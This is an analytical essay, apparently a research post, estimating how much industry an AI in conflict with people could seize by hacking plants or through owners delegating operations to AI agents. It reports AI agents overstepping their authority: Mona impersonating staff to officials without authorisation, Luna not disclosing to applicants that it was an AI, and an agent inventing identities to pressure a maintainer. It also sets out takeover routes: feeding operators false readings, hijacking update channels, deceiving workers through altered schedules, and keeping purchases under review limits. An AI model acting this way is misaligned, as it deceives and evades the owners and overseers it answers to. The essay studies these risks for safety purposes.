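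The system had learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and keeps those that score best. It set the valves on a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points. It had to keep the product pure and the liquid at the right level while using as much waste heat as possible. Operators had been adjusting these valves by hand because conventional automatic controllers could not do the job. Yokogawa and JSR reported that the product met its specifications throughout, even though rain and snow kept changing the temperature. A year later the plant, by then part of ENEOS Materials, adopted the system permanently.

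The operators no longer had to adjust those valves, but they still ran the rest of the plant, and people still did the maintenance. The trial is good evidence that software can make the minute-to-minute decisions in a process plant for weeks. It doesn't show how long the equipment would last with nobody there, since adjusting valves can't replace a leaking pump seal. The column also can make only what it was built to separate.

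### What a count of robots misses

Robot counts leave out most of the world's industrial equipment, some of which already runs with very few people. They don't include JSR's column, refineries, power stations, paper mills or blast furnaces. In FANUC's machining cells, the robots only load and unload, and the machine tools that cut the metal aren't counted.

It also leaves out the people, who do most of the work. The table uses the number of robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees in 2024. The regional figures come from the International Federation of Robotics, and the country figures come from I-Connect007, an electronics trade site. The last column assumes that each robot works around the clock at a person's pace and so replaces three workers on eight-hour shifts.

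| Place | Robots per 10,000 employees | Employees per robot | Robots' share of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,220 | 8 | 27% |
| Germany | 449 | 22 | 12% |
| Japan | 446 | 22 | 12% |
| Western Europe | 267 | 37 | 7% |
| North America | 204 | 49 | 6% |
| China | 166 | 60 | 5% |
| Asia | 131 | 76 | 4% |

These shares are rough, and the assumption that each robot does the work of three people could easily be wrong by a factor of two. But even if each robot did the work of six, people would still do more than half the work in South Korea and about 90% in China.

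But even the small shares in the last column are too high for an AI with no human help, because a single station that needs a person can stop a whole production line. The Japanese supplier Yazaki makes car parts containing cables and other flexible pieces, and assembling them still depends heavily on manual labour, according to News On Japan's *Yazaki Opens Physical AI Research Hub*. A body shop with hundreds of welding robots could therefore keep making car bodies for a while, but the plant could not finish any cars once the wiring ran out.

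More robots also mean more work for technicians. FANUC America can now train about 17,500 people a year, and its chief executive calls the availability of skilled workers one of the industry's greatest challenges, according to Processing Magazine's *FANUC opens largest automation training center in the US* (2026). FANUC has reason to say so because it sells training as well as robots, but the $18 million it spent on the new training centre suggests that its customers' robots still need people to look after them.

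China's factories have around 2 million industrial robots, according to the federation's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). At 166 robots per 10,000 employees, that implies about 120 million manufacturing workers. An AI that hacked all of those robots but had no workers would control about 5% of the work at most. If firms had instead delegated management to AI agents, the agents could also direct the workers and control most of the other 95%, for as long as the workers kept turning up.

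## Seizing factories and robots by hacking

To use a factory without its owner's consent, an AI would have to get into the plant's network, take control of the equipment, keep access long enough to matter, and make the plant produce something useful to the AI. In 2026, AI systems broke into simulated company networks and moved real industrial equipment in a laboratory. There is much less evidence that they could stay hidden from a good security team, and hardly any that they could get useful goods out of a plant whose owners want them to stop.

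### Reaching the plant's network

A manufacturer usually has an office network for email, orders and accounts, and a separate network for the machines, with firewalls in between. Intruders mostly start in the office network and then look for a way into the machine network.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can break into companies by having them attack simulated networks, called "cyber ranges", without human help. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, although AISI had not planted a way in. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost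 $168. At that price, an AI could attack a thousand such networks for less than $200,000.

A real company might be harder to break into than Zero Energy, which had a small network defended only by automated software. A mistake in the set-up also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against misuse too, but this matters less here because an AI in conflict with people would be unlikely to refuse to attack them. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* notes that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

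Zero Energy's target was a set of office-type computers. Another AISI range, Cooling Tower, is described in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could not complete it. AISI pointed out that the model got stuck in the office part of the network, so the failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. A newer version later completed the attack in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The model started with access to the network, which nobody was defending.

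The three-in-ten figure is probably already out of date. If office networks were the main obstacle, the models that solved Zero Energy should do much better. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and the next two models it tested were well ahead of that trend.

In January 2026 an unidentified intruder got into the office network of the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and had Claude do most of the technical work. The industrial security firm Dragos later examined the evidence, and its report *AI in the Breach* describes how Claude, within hours, picked out a server that linked the offices to the water system's controls, though the intruder had not asked it to look for one. Claude then tried to log in. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*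 reports that every attempt failed and the intruder went back to stealing data. Dragos found no evidence that anyone reached the controls. The case is decent evidence that AI can find a route to a plant's machinery that the intruder doesn't know exists, and that ordinary precautions could still block that route at the start of 2026.

Some plants don't have that barrier, because their owners have left the controllers reachable from the internet. These controllers are small, rugged computers that switch motors, pumps and valves. On 19 August 2026, American agencies including the FBI warned that attackers were using AI to write scripts targeting Siemens S7 controllers, which factories, power companies and water utilities use. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the agencies thought the attackers were studying the equipment so they could disrupt it later.

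Planning such an attack used to require a specialist. The security company Frenos gave ten AI models information about industrial targets and asked them for complete attack plans a total of 2,520 times. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three of the models succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts, while the best American model with freely available weights succeeded in 5%. The models only wrote plans, and Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* adds that they sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they didn't have.

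### Commanding the equipment

The best evidence on what AI can do once it reaches the machines comes from Booz Allen Hamilton, an American consultancy that sells security services. It built a mock factory in a laboratory, with hundreds of devices, including real controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm. Firewalls divided the network into zones, as in a working one. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) ("Booz Allen warns of very rapid AI attacks on industrial systems") says the staff gave two unnamed models the network's boundaries and some general directions, but no technical documents.

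The models met all eight of Booz Allen's objectives. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*. In another, a model found the robotic arm, took administrative control, worked out how far the arm could move, and moved it. One model found a gateway that was already logged in to 14 devices, including every controller it had identified, so one break-in gave it a route to all of them.

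Some defences worked for a while. One controller at first refused a stop command, and an equipment setting blocked a remote motor start in one run, but the models often found another method. A person had to approve every break-in and physical action, so the test is a poor guide to what the models would do on their own. The approvals didn't add to the models' skill, but they may have prevented some expensive mistakes. *The Factory Is Still Running*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, notes that the company chose the objectives and the environment, and that other groups would need to repeat the tests to show how widely the results apply.

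The security firm Forescout had more difficulty when it used Claude to adapt an attack that already worked on one controller to a similar controller from the same manufacturer. The final stage took eight and a half hours, spread over several days, and cost $535.74. A researcher had to steer Claude out of dead ends and supply missing information. Forescout concedes that the researcher might have done the job faster and more cheaply alone. But once the attack worked, Claude produced two useful variants in only 12 minutes.

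The researchers then tried to extend the attack so that they could keep issuing commands to the controller. One of Claude's attempts permanently broke the device.

Forescout's task was harder than Booz Allen's because it tried to run its own software on the controller, whereas Booz Allen's models mostly used functions the equipment already offered. Forescout also used Claude Opus 4.6, which is no longer among the strongest models, so an AI would probably need less human help now. The lesson from the broken controller will last longer. Breaking a controller would satisfy a saboteur, but an AI that wanted to use the plant would lose part of its industrial base and need a technician to replace the controller.

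Taking over a real production line could be easier than Booz Allen's test in one respect, because the robots in a car plant already contain the programs for the car they are building. An AI that wanted more of the same car could leave the programs alone and just prevent people from stopping the line. It would need much finer control of the equipment to make anything else.

### Staying hidden

How useful a hacked factory is to an AI depends on how long the AI can keep its access. Sixteen minutes may be long enough to stop a plant, but production requires continued access.

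None of the AI tests above measured this against people trying to catch the intruder. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the Zero Energy results are no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Security software in Booz Allen's laboratory flagged some of the models' activity.

Many plants don't have a capable security team, though. Only 21% of industrial security leaders say they have a complete inventory of their operational technology, according to SecurityWeek, and a company can't easily notice something odd about a device it doesn't know it owns. A security executive told Sabin that AI agents can already explore a network and analyse large amounts of data without necessarily setting off alerts. The attackers in the August warning disguised their tools as ordinary monitoring software.

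Subtle sabotage can stay hidden for a long time. In 2026 the research group SentinelLabs uncovered a program called fast16, whose main parts date from 2005. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* explains that it corrupts the results of engineering simulations, including some relevant to nuclear weapons, rather than machinery, so engineers get wrong answers with no sign of a problem.

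Production would be harder to hide because the products are physical. Someone has to load the materials and take away the goods, and customers complain when their orders don't arrive. One of Booz Allen's models suggested sending commands to the controllers while showing the operators false readings. That might hide the temperature inside a sealed vessel, but it would not hide workers assembling the wrong product.

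An AI might have more success with machines that run unattended, such as FANUC's machining cells. If it secretly switched a cell to different parts on a Friday evening, it could get a weekend of production before somebody found the parts on Monday morning, provided the bins contained suitable metal.

The AI could also hide in the computer systems of many plants without using the machines, then take control of them all when open conflict began. This would give it the most machines at the start, but it would reveal itself just when every owner had a reason to look for intruders and disconnect the equipment.

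### One supplier, many machines

Breaking into factories one at a time would alert the others after the first few. An AI could avoid this by breaking in through a company that supplies many of them.

Makers of robots and vehicles often send new software to their machines over the internet. The maker puts an update on a server, and each machine checks that the update comes from the maker before installing it. An intruder who controlled the server and could pass that check could send the same instructions to every connected machine the company had sold, and reaching many factories would be hardly any harder than reaching one.

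In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) worry most about robots that can move around, handle objects and run a powerful AI on their own computers. Such robots might be "one software update or hack away" from serving an enemy state or a rogue AI. In their most detailed scenario, robots and driverless vehicles carry explosives to the fuel tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, while other vehicles block the roads and railways.

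The scenario is hypothetical, and the paper is mainly about hijacked robots that spy, intimidate, attack or disrupt. That focus makes sense for a paper on national security, but hijacked robots are also more practical for attacks than for manufacturing. A delivery robot can block a road wherever it is, but it can help make motors only if it is in a motor factory, with tools it can use and parts to work on.

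One defence Vermeer and colleagues discuss is to let robots accept updates only while wired to an authorised charging station. They also suggest building robots for particular tasks, with no more strength or computing power than those tasks require. This would limit the damage from a hijacking and make the robots less useful to an AI that wanted to build things. Most factory robots are already restricted in this way.

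Attackers have used one supplier's network to cut off many machines in several countries at once. On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, they got into the management network of the satellite operator Viasat and disabled tens of thousands of customers' modems. As a result, the German company Enercon lost its remote connection to about 5,800 wind turbines in central Europe. The turbines kept generating electricity on their own controls, and the attackers gained none of it.

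If an AI today hacked all of the roughly 54,000 humanoid robots installed since the start of 2025, most of them would be in laboratories, showrooms and data-collection centres. The robots might be able to leave these buildings, but they would still need somewhere to charge and someone to repair them.

### Breaking a plant and running one

Attackers rarely damage or stop physical equipment. TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* reports that the security company Waterfall counted 57 cyberattacks with physical effects worldwide in 2025. The Russian security company Kaspersky reviewed about forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026, and only a handful reached the machinery. Its researchers called many modern attempts to interfere with industrial equipment "timid, lazy, or clumsy".

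Help Net Security argues from these cases that attackers rarely have the necessary knowledge of the industrial process. An intruder at an Israeli food producer changed the settings of a refrigeration system so that liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. Sending the commands was easy, but the attacker had to know which settings would do the damage. The developers of ZionSiphon, a program aimed at Israeli water plants, never finished the part that would have changed the equipment's settings, and an error made the program delete itself before reaching that part.

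Running a plant takes far more of this knowledge than breaking one. The attacker at the food producer needed to know one way compressors fail. Someone repurposing the same refrigeration system would have to know the right pressures and temperatures, keep them steady as conditions changed and recognise early signs of trouble. They would also have to avoid mistakes that ruin a batch, whereas such mistakes would help a saboteur.

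Attackers can also stop a plant without knowing anything about its process. The intruders who halted Jaguar Land Rover's British factories may never have touched a robot. ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories* reports that attacks on American water utilities left several firms unable to see their equipment, some of which shut down. In 2026 attackers knocked a British gas-turbine plant offline for four days. None of these attackers used the plants to make anything for themselves.

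Criminals regularly install software on other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, which is the closest thing to hijacked production. In 2018 the security company Radiflow found such software on the network that monitored a European water utility's equipment. This worked because mining needs only a processor and electricity, the owner was paying for both, and the product could be sent over the internet. An AI could steal computing time in the same way, which would be valuable to it, but physical goods such as steel beams would still have to be transported by lorry.

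This record is weaker evidence about AI than it might seem, because it reflects human attackers' motives as well as their abilities. One analyst told TechTarget that organised criminals have little interest in causing physical harm because they want money and hurting people is bad for business. Criminals have even less reason to run a stolen factory, since they can buy whatever it makes. An AI in open conflict with humanity might be unable to buy those goods, and would then have a reason to run the factory itself.

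### What a more capable AI could supply

One could reply that a sufficiently capable AI would know how the plant works. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, an older report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, predicted that modelling an industrial process with machine learning would help advanced attackers but do little for weaker ones. The Monterrey intrusion only partly fits this prediction. The intruder showed no real knowledge of industrial systems, and Claude supplied enough to identify the right target but not enough to get in.

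AI has also sped up this type of work for defenders. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes how researchers at an American national laboratory used Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant in far less time than they would otherwise have needed. Technical drawings and manuals are often public. A plant's controllers contain more specific information, and the FBI found that intruders in the American attacks had copied project files from them.

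Missing knowledge therefore probably wouldn't stop a much more capable AI for long, at least in a plant it wanted to keep running as before. The AI at JSR's chemical plant set the valves for weeks, though with the owner's help. Unwritten knowledge, of the kind Lee describes in chip plants, would take longer to acquire because an AI would need time to watch the machines.

An AI might get workers to do the physical jobs by deceiving them. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* reports that in one AISI test, an agent invented online identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. Factory workers might be easier to mislead because many already take their instructions from a screen. If an AI secretly altered the production schedule, they could spend a shift making products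 for the AI, believing the company had ordered them.

In that situation the AI would have almost everything it needed, because the owner would keep paying for wages and electricity and the suppliers would keep delivering. A hidden hack can thus give an AI some of the advantages of delegation until someone notices. But the arrangement depends on a false belief that a phone call from head office could correct, and managers would have strong reason to make that call once open conflict began.

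Paying workers is more robust because they would not have to be fooled. If an AI needed 200 people to run a plant and offered each $80,000 a year, twice the usual pay of an American manual worker, the wages would come to $16 million a year. An AI that could break into a thousand companies might well be able to steal or earn that much. But the workers would still need daily access to a plant that someone else owns. The AI could avoid this problem by renting a building and hiring them openly through its own company, but it would not have got that factory by hacking.

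Besides knowledge and labour, a factory needs electricity, materials, spare parts and transport. An AI could try to obtain these by hacking other companies. This is plausible for a few deliveries, since thieves already hack freight firms to redirect lorries. Supplying a whole factory this way would be much harder. If a plant depends on ten outside suppliers and the AI has a 90% chance of keeping each one delivering, the chance that all ten deliver is 35%, assuming the failures are independent. Those suppliers also depend on suppliers of their own, and stock on site would only delay a shortage.

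The chances of controlling each supplier might not be independent. An AI good enough to control nine suppliers could probably control the tenth, and one that had seized an entire regional economy at once would have the suppliers along with the factory. Even then, it would rely on drivers, miners and electricity workers who had not agreed to help. It would need to deceive or pay them all during a conflict, while their employers and governments were telling them to stop.

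### How much an AI might get

The share of factory work an AI could seize by hacking can be estimated roughly, though some of the inputs are guesses. Robots do around 5% of the world's factory work, on the generous assumption that each one replaces three workers. An AI that seized a fifth of them through a few suppliers' update channels would control machines that do about 1% of that work. If one in ten of those robots could keep running overnight without people, the AI would have 0.1% after the first shift, and less once the materials ran out.

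Refineries, power stations and other plants with small crews would add to this, possibly by more than the robots do. The AI could use their output only if it could store it or deliver it to a factory it controlled. Even if these plants raised the total tenfold, the AI would have 1% of industry, a third of the invented 3% used so far for the hacking path. Without them, it would start with 0.1% and need ten doublings to match human industry. Its machines would be scattered and nobody would be repairing them, so it might never manage the first doubling.

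The estimate could change quickly if general-purpose robots became common. The number of humanoids installed since the start of 2025 more than tripled in the first nine months of 2026. If the total tripled every year, it would reach about 13 million in five years. Working around the clock at a person's pace, they could do the work of 39 million people, about a third of China's manufacturing workforce. They could also load machines, drive in replacement bolts and unload lorries. Today, a hacked factory would stop without people to do these jobs.

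An AI that seized those robots by hacking a few manufacturers would get much of the labour it now lacks. But companies would buy 13 million humanoids only if they had useful work for them, and they would probably use AI to direct that work. Growth in the number of robots would therefore make hacking more rewarding, but it would also put more industry under AI management with the owners' consent.

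## How companies hand operations to AI agents

A company that buys robots has to decide who schedules them, orders their parts and tells the technicians what to repair first. If it gives these jobs to AI agents, it will probably let them only give advice at first, then grant them permissions one at a time.

### From advice to investment

The table shows how the owner of a factory that makes electric motors might hand it over in five stages.

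| Stage | What the agents gain | What people can still undo |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Permission to read sales, stock and maintenance records | Everything, by ignoring the advice |
| Routine tasks | A login to the ordering system and a limit of, say, $5,000 an order | Most orders, by cancelling them or returning the goods |
| Whole processes | Logins to several systems, a yearly budget and the right to pay invoices | Future orders, once someone has relearned the job |
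| Staff and suppliers | The right to agree contracts, set shifts, and hire and dismiss people | Instructions that nobody has followed yet, and contracts on whatever terms they allow |
| Investment | A say over which machines, buildings and other firms the company buys | Plans, but not completed purchases |

An agent that only gives advice can't place orders itself, but it still has what Aghion and Tirole call real authority if the manager approves its recommendations without reading them. Managers already consult AI on serious matters. Fortune (2025) described American bosses who asked it whether to dismiss people, when few companies had coherent rules for this.

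Once an agent handles routine tasks, its mistakes cost money, but the owner can usually go back to working without it. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Starbucks quietly retired its AI agent just months after deployment* that the company dropped an AI system for managing stock after nine months. The system had miscounted stock and slowed baristas down. Giving it up was presumably easy, since baristas can count the stock themselves.

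Taking back a whole process is harder. Say the agents place 200 orders a day and a human buyer can manage 20. The factory would need ten buyers to take over purchasing again, but by then it might employ only two, and they might not remember which suppliers deliver on Sundays. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this loss of skill can begin early, because firms and workers have less reason to invest in an ability they expect AI to have soon. A factory could therefore run short of good buyers before the agents can fully replace them.

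When agents manage staff and suppliers, people get into the habit of cooperating with them. After a few years, workers may follow the instructions on their screens without thinking about who wrote them, and suppliers may ship whatever an agent orders because it has always paid. A manager can reverse an instruction with a phone call, but can't cancel a two-year supply contract that easily.

Investment decisions would matter most to an AI's starting industrial base, because they determine what a factory can make and how long it could run without outside help. Agents that made these decisions might buy a backup generator, a year's stock of copper wire and a neighbouring machine shop, each for an ordinary business reason. An owner who grew suspicious could refuse the next purchase, but the factory would still have what the agents had already bought.

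Manufacturers seem to be mostly in the first two stages, since they still make little use of agents in production. The AI at the former JSR chemical plant is in permanent use, but it can't buy anything or tell anyone what to do. Kulveit and colleagues list product recommendation, trading and logistics as areas where companies already leave some choices to software, but they accept that individual people still guide most economic activity.

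### What AI-run businesses have done

The businesses that have gone furthest in handing operations to AI agents are tiny and sell snacks, candles and coffee. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, sets them up to find out what the agents can manage. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) states that the aim is to expose safety problems before they cause widespread harm. According to the Observer, the founders believe that AI-run firms are coming regardless and would rather run the first ones themselves while monitoring every interaction. The founders also get a lot of publicity. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) calls their shop a stunt, but one that could foreshadow what ordinary businesses will do.

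Andon began with a vending machine in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) published part of the instructions to the model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Under these instructions, the model owned the machine, had to make a profit by stocking popular products, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The business lost money at first. Anthropic's staff talked the model into steep discounts, and it once claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Anthropic later suggested that the model had made decisions like a friend who just wants to be nice.

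The two companies then updated the system and added two more agents, one to design merchandise and one to act as chief executive. The Observer reports that the business eventually became profitable and expanded to Anthropic's offices in New York and London. Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) reports that a similar machine in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom did worse because people quickly manipulated the agent.

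In 2026 Andon took a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco at $7,500 a month. It gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open the shop and make a profit. Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at first, found contractors on Yelp and arranged rubbish collection and a security system. It also interviewed about 20 job applicants by video call with its camera off, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). It didn't always tell them it was an AI. The shop opened on 1 April with two employees. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) describes empty front windows, no price tags and far too many candles.

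Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and asks "the Board" when a tool breaks or it is unsure about strategy, according to its own account in Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*. A model's description of its own independence is weak evidence, but Andon has published much better evidence about one decision, the dismissal of an employee.

Luna had written an attendance policy under which three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days could lead to a written warning. One employee then came late to 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna kept excusing the lateness because it had lost track of the policy. Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* reports from the logs that Andon then asked Luna to search its memory for the staff handbook. Luna found it and proposed a verbal warning. Andon then told Luna that formal conversations with the employee had already taken place, and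 Luna recommended dismissal. Andon's staff reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

Andon announced that this was, to its knowledge, the first time an AI boss had fired a human. In the same post, which The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) quotes, it admitted that it had to remind Luna to act. Luna, by then running on Claude Opus 4.8, made the final judgment, but people raised the question, pointed Luna to the handbook and supplied the fact that changed its answer. In July, after Andon had moved Luna to the newer Claude Fable 5, an employee opened the shop 91 minutes late and Luna logged it as "no issue".

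The employee Luna dismissed had also ignored its orders. Luna approved a trip to buy snacks with the company card and then withdrew its approval, but the employee bought them anyway. Another time the employee left the shop mid-shift while working alone. Luna sent a message beginning with "STOP", and the door camera showed the shop open and empty. A colleague told Pirate Wires that the staff's supervisor was "a damn near non-entity". The employee disobeyed Luna even though it had the owners' full support at the time.

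Luna estimated the shop's monthly costs at about $14,300 and its revenue at $6,000 to $8,000, which implies a loss of $6,300 to $8,300 a month. This is consistent with the bank balance, which fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later, or by about $7,800 a month, according to NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*. At that rate, the money will run out in the spring of 2027, with almost two years left on the lease.

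Andon's café in Stockholm opened in mid-April, managed by Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes how Mona read the lease, listed urgent tasks, hired two baristas and negotiated with suppliers. The café took 44,000 kronor (about $4,700) in two weeks. But Mona missed order deadlines with its main wholesaler five times, and a barista came in on his day off for one emergency delivery at five in the morning. It also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. Willison (2026) relays Andon's account that Mona bought 22.5 kg of tinned tomatoes for the sandwiches when fresh ones kept spoiling. The baristas displayed such purchases on a shelf called the "Hall of Shame".

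Mona also impersonated Andon employees in emails to city officials, without authorisation. The Observer reports that it did so when applying for an alcohol licence because it believed officials would give a human priority. An agent with an email account can therefore use more authority than its owner intended, at least until somebody checks.

By May the café had less than $5,000 left of its original budget, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that by November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days. If customers spend $7 each, that is under $70 a day, compared with more than $300 a day in the first two weeks. One reason, according to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* ("Handing a café to an 'AI boss'"), is that Mona had stopped ordering pastries and fresh food to avoid waste,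 and people who came in for lunch walked out.

On many days, Mona's computing costs at least as much as the café takes in. That expense would matter far less in a factory. If an AI manager cost a thousand times as much, $70,000 a day, it would add $70 to the cost of each car at a company that builds a thousand cars a day. The losses at the shop and the café are also hard to interpret because Andon didn't run a matching business with a human manager, who might also have lost money with the same rent and candles.

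These businesses show that a company can already give an AI agent a budget, suppliers and staff with very little difficulty. But people made the largest commitment, the San Francisco lease, which Andon signed itself. Three years' rent comes to $270,000, or 2.7 times the money Andon gave Luna.

### What the owner can legally take back

Luna runs the San Francisco shop, but the shop belongs to a subsidiary of Andon Labs, which also formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay. No major legal system treats an AI as a person, so an AI can't own a factory or sign a contract in its own name.

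Contracts that an agent makes for a company will usually bind the company. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two programs can form a contract even if no human knew about it or read the terms. Companies also can't easily blame the software for its mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information that its website's chatbot had given a passenger, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

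This liability gives owners a reason to keep checking. The tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a case about software that systematically filtered out certain job applicants, according to *From Hire to Fire*, an article in a University of Miami law review. The company also agreed to restrict its use of automated hiring tools. Another applicant has sued Workday, which supplies hiring software to other companies, after being rejected more than a hundred times when applying through its systems.

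To withdraw an agent's authority, the owner would cancel its logins and payment cards, then tell the bank, suppliers and staff to stop accepting its instructions. Telling them matters because, in common-law countries, a company can remain bound to someone who reasonably believed that its representative still had authority, and courts might well apply a similar rule to software. Existing contracts would normally continue, so if Mona's agents had ordered a year's coffee, Andon would have to pay or negotiate its way out.

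The law thus leaves an AI-run firm's owner with nearly all the formal power. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that some AI systems may nevertheless come to "effectively own themselves". A company whose human directors sign whatever its agents draft would be close to that. Its agents would still have only nominal control, because the directors could stop signing, but the directors might not be able to enforce that decision during a conflict.

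### Whether competition would force the handover

Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition would push owners to give agents control of large factories, even if no AI sought power. They expect AI eventually to make better and faster decisions about investment, supply chains and the use of resources, so a company that kept strict human oversight could become uncompetitive. A firm can also copy an AI worker for the price of the computing, while a human expert takes years to train. Minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes mostly don't apply to AI. Labour receives about 60% of American GDP, so companies that replace it could save a great deal.

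*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a related argument about countries. Those with more AI chips could outcompete the rest, because large numbers of capable AI agents would in effect turn capital into labour. The paper also warns of self-reinforcing dependence, in which each job that people hand over makes it harder to manage without AI and easier to hand over the next. The motor factory with two buyers left is a small example of this.

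For competition to put a large part of industry under AI management, four things would have to be true.

1. AI agents make business decisions better or more cheaply than people do.
2. Human checks cost firms more than they save.
3. Firms that delegate more either displace the others or persuade them to follow.
4. Governments, workers and customers don't stop the process.

The agents running Andon's shop and café clearly don't make better decisions than a competent human manager would, and nobody will feel pressure to copy a business that loses $7,800 a month. But it would be unwise to assume that agents will stay this bad at running businesses. Luna's worst failing was forgetting its own handbook, and Mona's was placing orders late or twice. Better memory and scheduling tools might largely fix both problems. The vending business went from losses to profit after fairly modest changes.

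The cost of human checks is more debatable. Kulveit and colleagues think that close oversight may fail because AI labour would be too fast, large and complex for people to follow. But an owner doesn't have to follow all of it. If the motor factory's agents make 1,000 decisions a day and 20 of them account for most of the money, a manager could review those 20 in a morning. The review would be worth the manager's salary if it stopped one bad deal like those that people at The Wall Street Journal got from their vending machine. Andon has a system that continuously compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts staff when Luna breaks a rule. Competition should remove only the checks that cost more than the mistakes they prevent.

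However, these checks catch expensive mistakes, and an AI preparing for a conflict could avoid making any. With a limit of $5,000 an order, an agent that placed ten orders a day could spend $12.5 million on supplies such as spare parts and copper wire in 250 working days without a manager reviewing any of them. An owner would have to look at the pattern of purchases to notice, and a firm has little commercial reason to pay for that if every order looks sensible.

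How quickly delegation would spread depends on whether AI-run firms displace other firms or other firms copy them. If AI-run firms started with 0.1% of industrial output and grew 10% a year relative to everyone else, they would take about 64 years to reach 30%. They would take 15 years with a relative gain of 50% a year, and almost nine if they doubled relative to the rest every year. Displacement alone would be slow unless the advantage were enormous. Existing manufacturers could get there much faster by giving more authority to agents they already use, in factories they already own. But each owner would have to choose to do this, and some will decide against it, as Starbucks did.

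In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, disputes the assumption that society would let all this happen. Jedlička argues that gradual scenarios include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows them down, and that they treat people as onlookers. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers later attacked threshing machines, and Hollywood's writers more recently went on strike for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects stronger resistance as AI displaces highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise.

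This criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, and that strikes lose their force once AI can do the strikers' work. They think economies have served people fairly well largely because production depended on them. The historical examples don't refute this. Jedlička concedes that machine-breaking's direct impact was often short-lived, and power looms spread anyway.

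Strikes in factories should keep their force for longer than Kulveit and colleagues' general argument suggests. Their argument concerns AI that can replace labour across the economy. Robots do only about 5% of factory work today, so production would soon stop if an AI manager provoked its workers into striking. Office staff could lose their bargaining power years before assembly workers do.

Some of Jedlička's other mechanisms would also support delegation. He describes lock-in, in which routines and money already spent make a choice hard to reverse even if it wasn't the best one. Railway gauges are a classic case. He also imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", workers and firms who would defend AI politically because their income depends on it. For example, people in a town whose only large employer was an AI-run factory might well defend the factory.

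Jedlička's most useful point for estimating how much industry an AI would start with is that countries will differ. Kulveit and colleagues describe global disempowerment, while Jedlička expects China's ruling party to keep tighter control over how companies deploy AI, and the European Union to soften the shocks with regulation and social protection. China has about two-fifths of the world's industrial robots. If its government kept agents from running factories, an AI could gain control of most firms everywhere else and still lack the largest single part of world industry. But a government that wanted AI-run factories could mandate them much faster than a market would produce them.

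Competition will probably push firms to hand most purchasing and scheduling to agents, since acting quickly is profitable there and a firm can tolerate occasional mistakes. The argument is weaker for investment, because large purchases are few, so waiting for human approval slows a firm very little, and owners and banks have strong reasons to want a say.

### Automated firms that trade with each other

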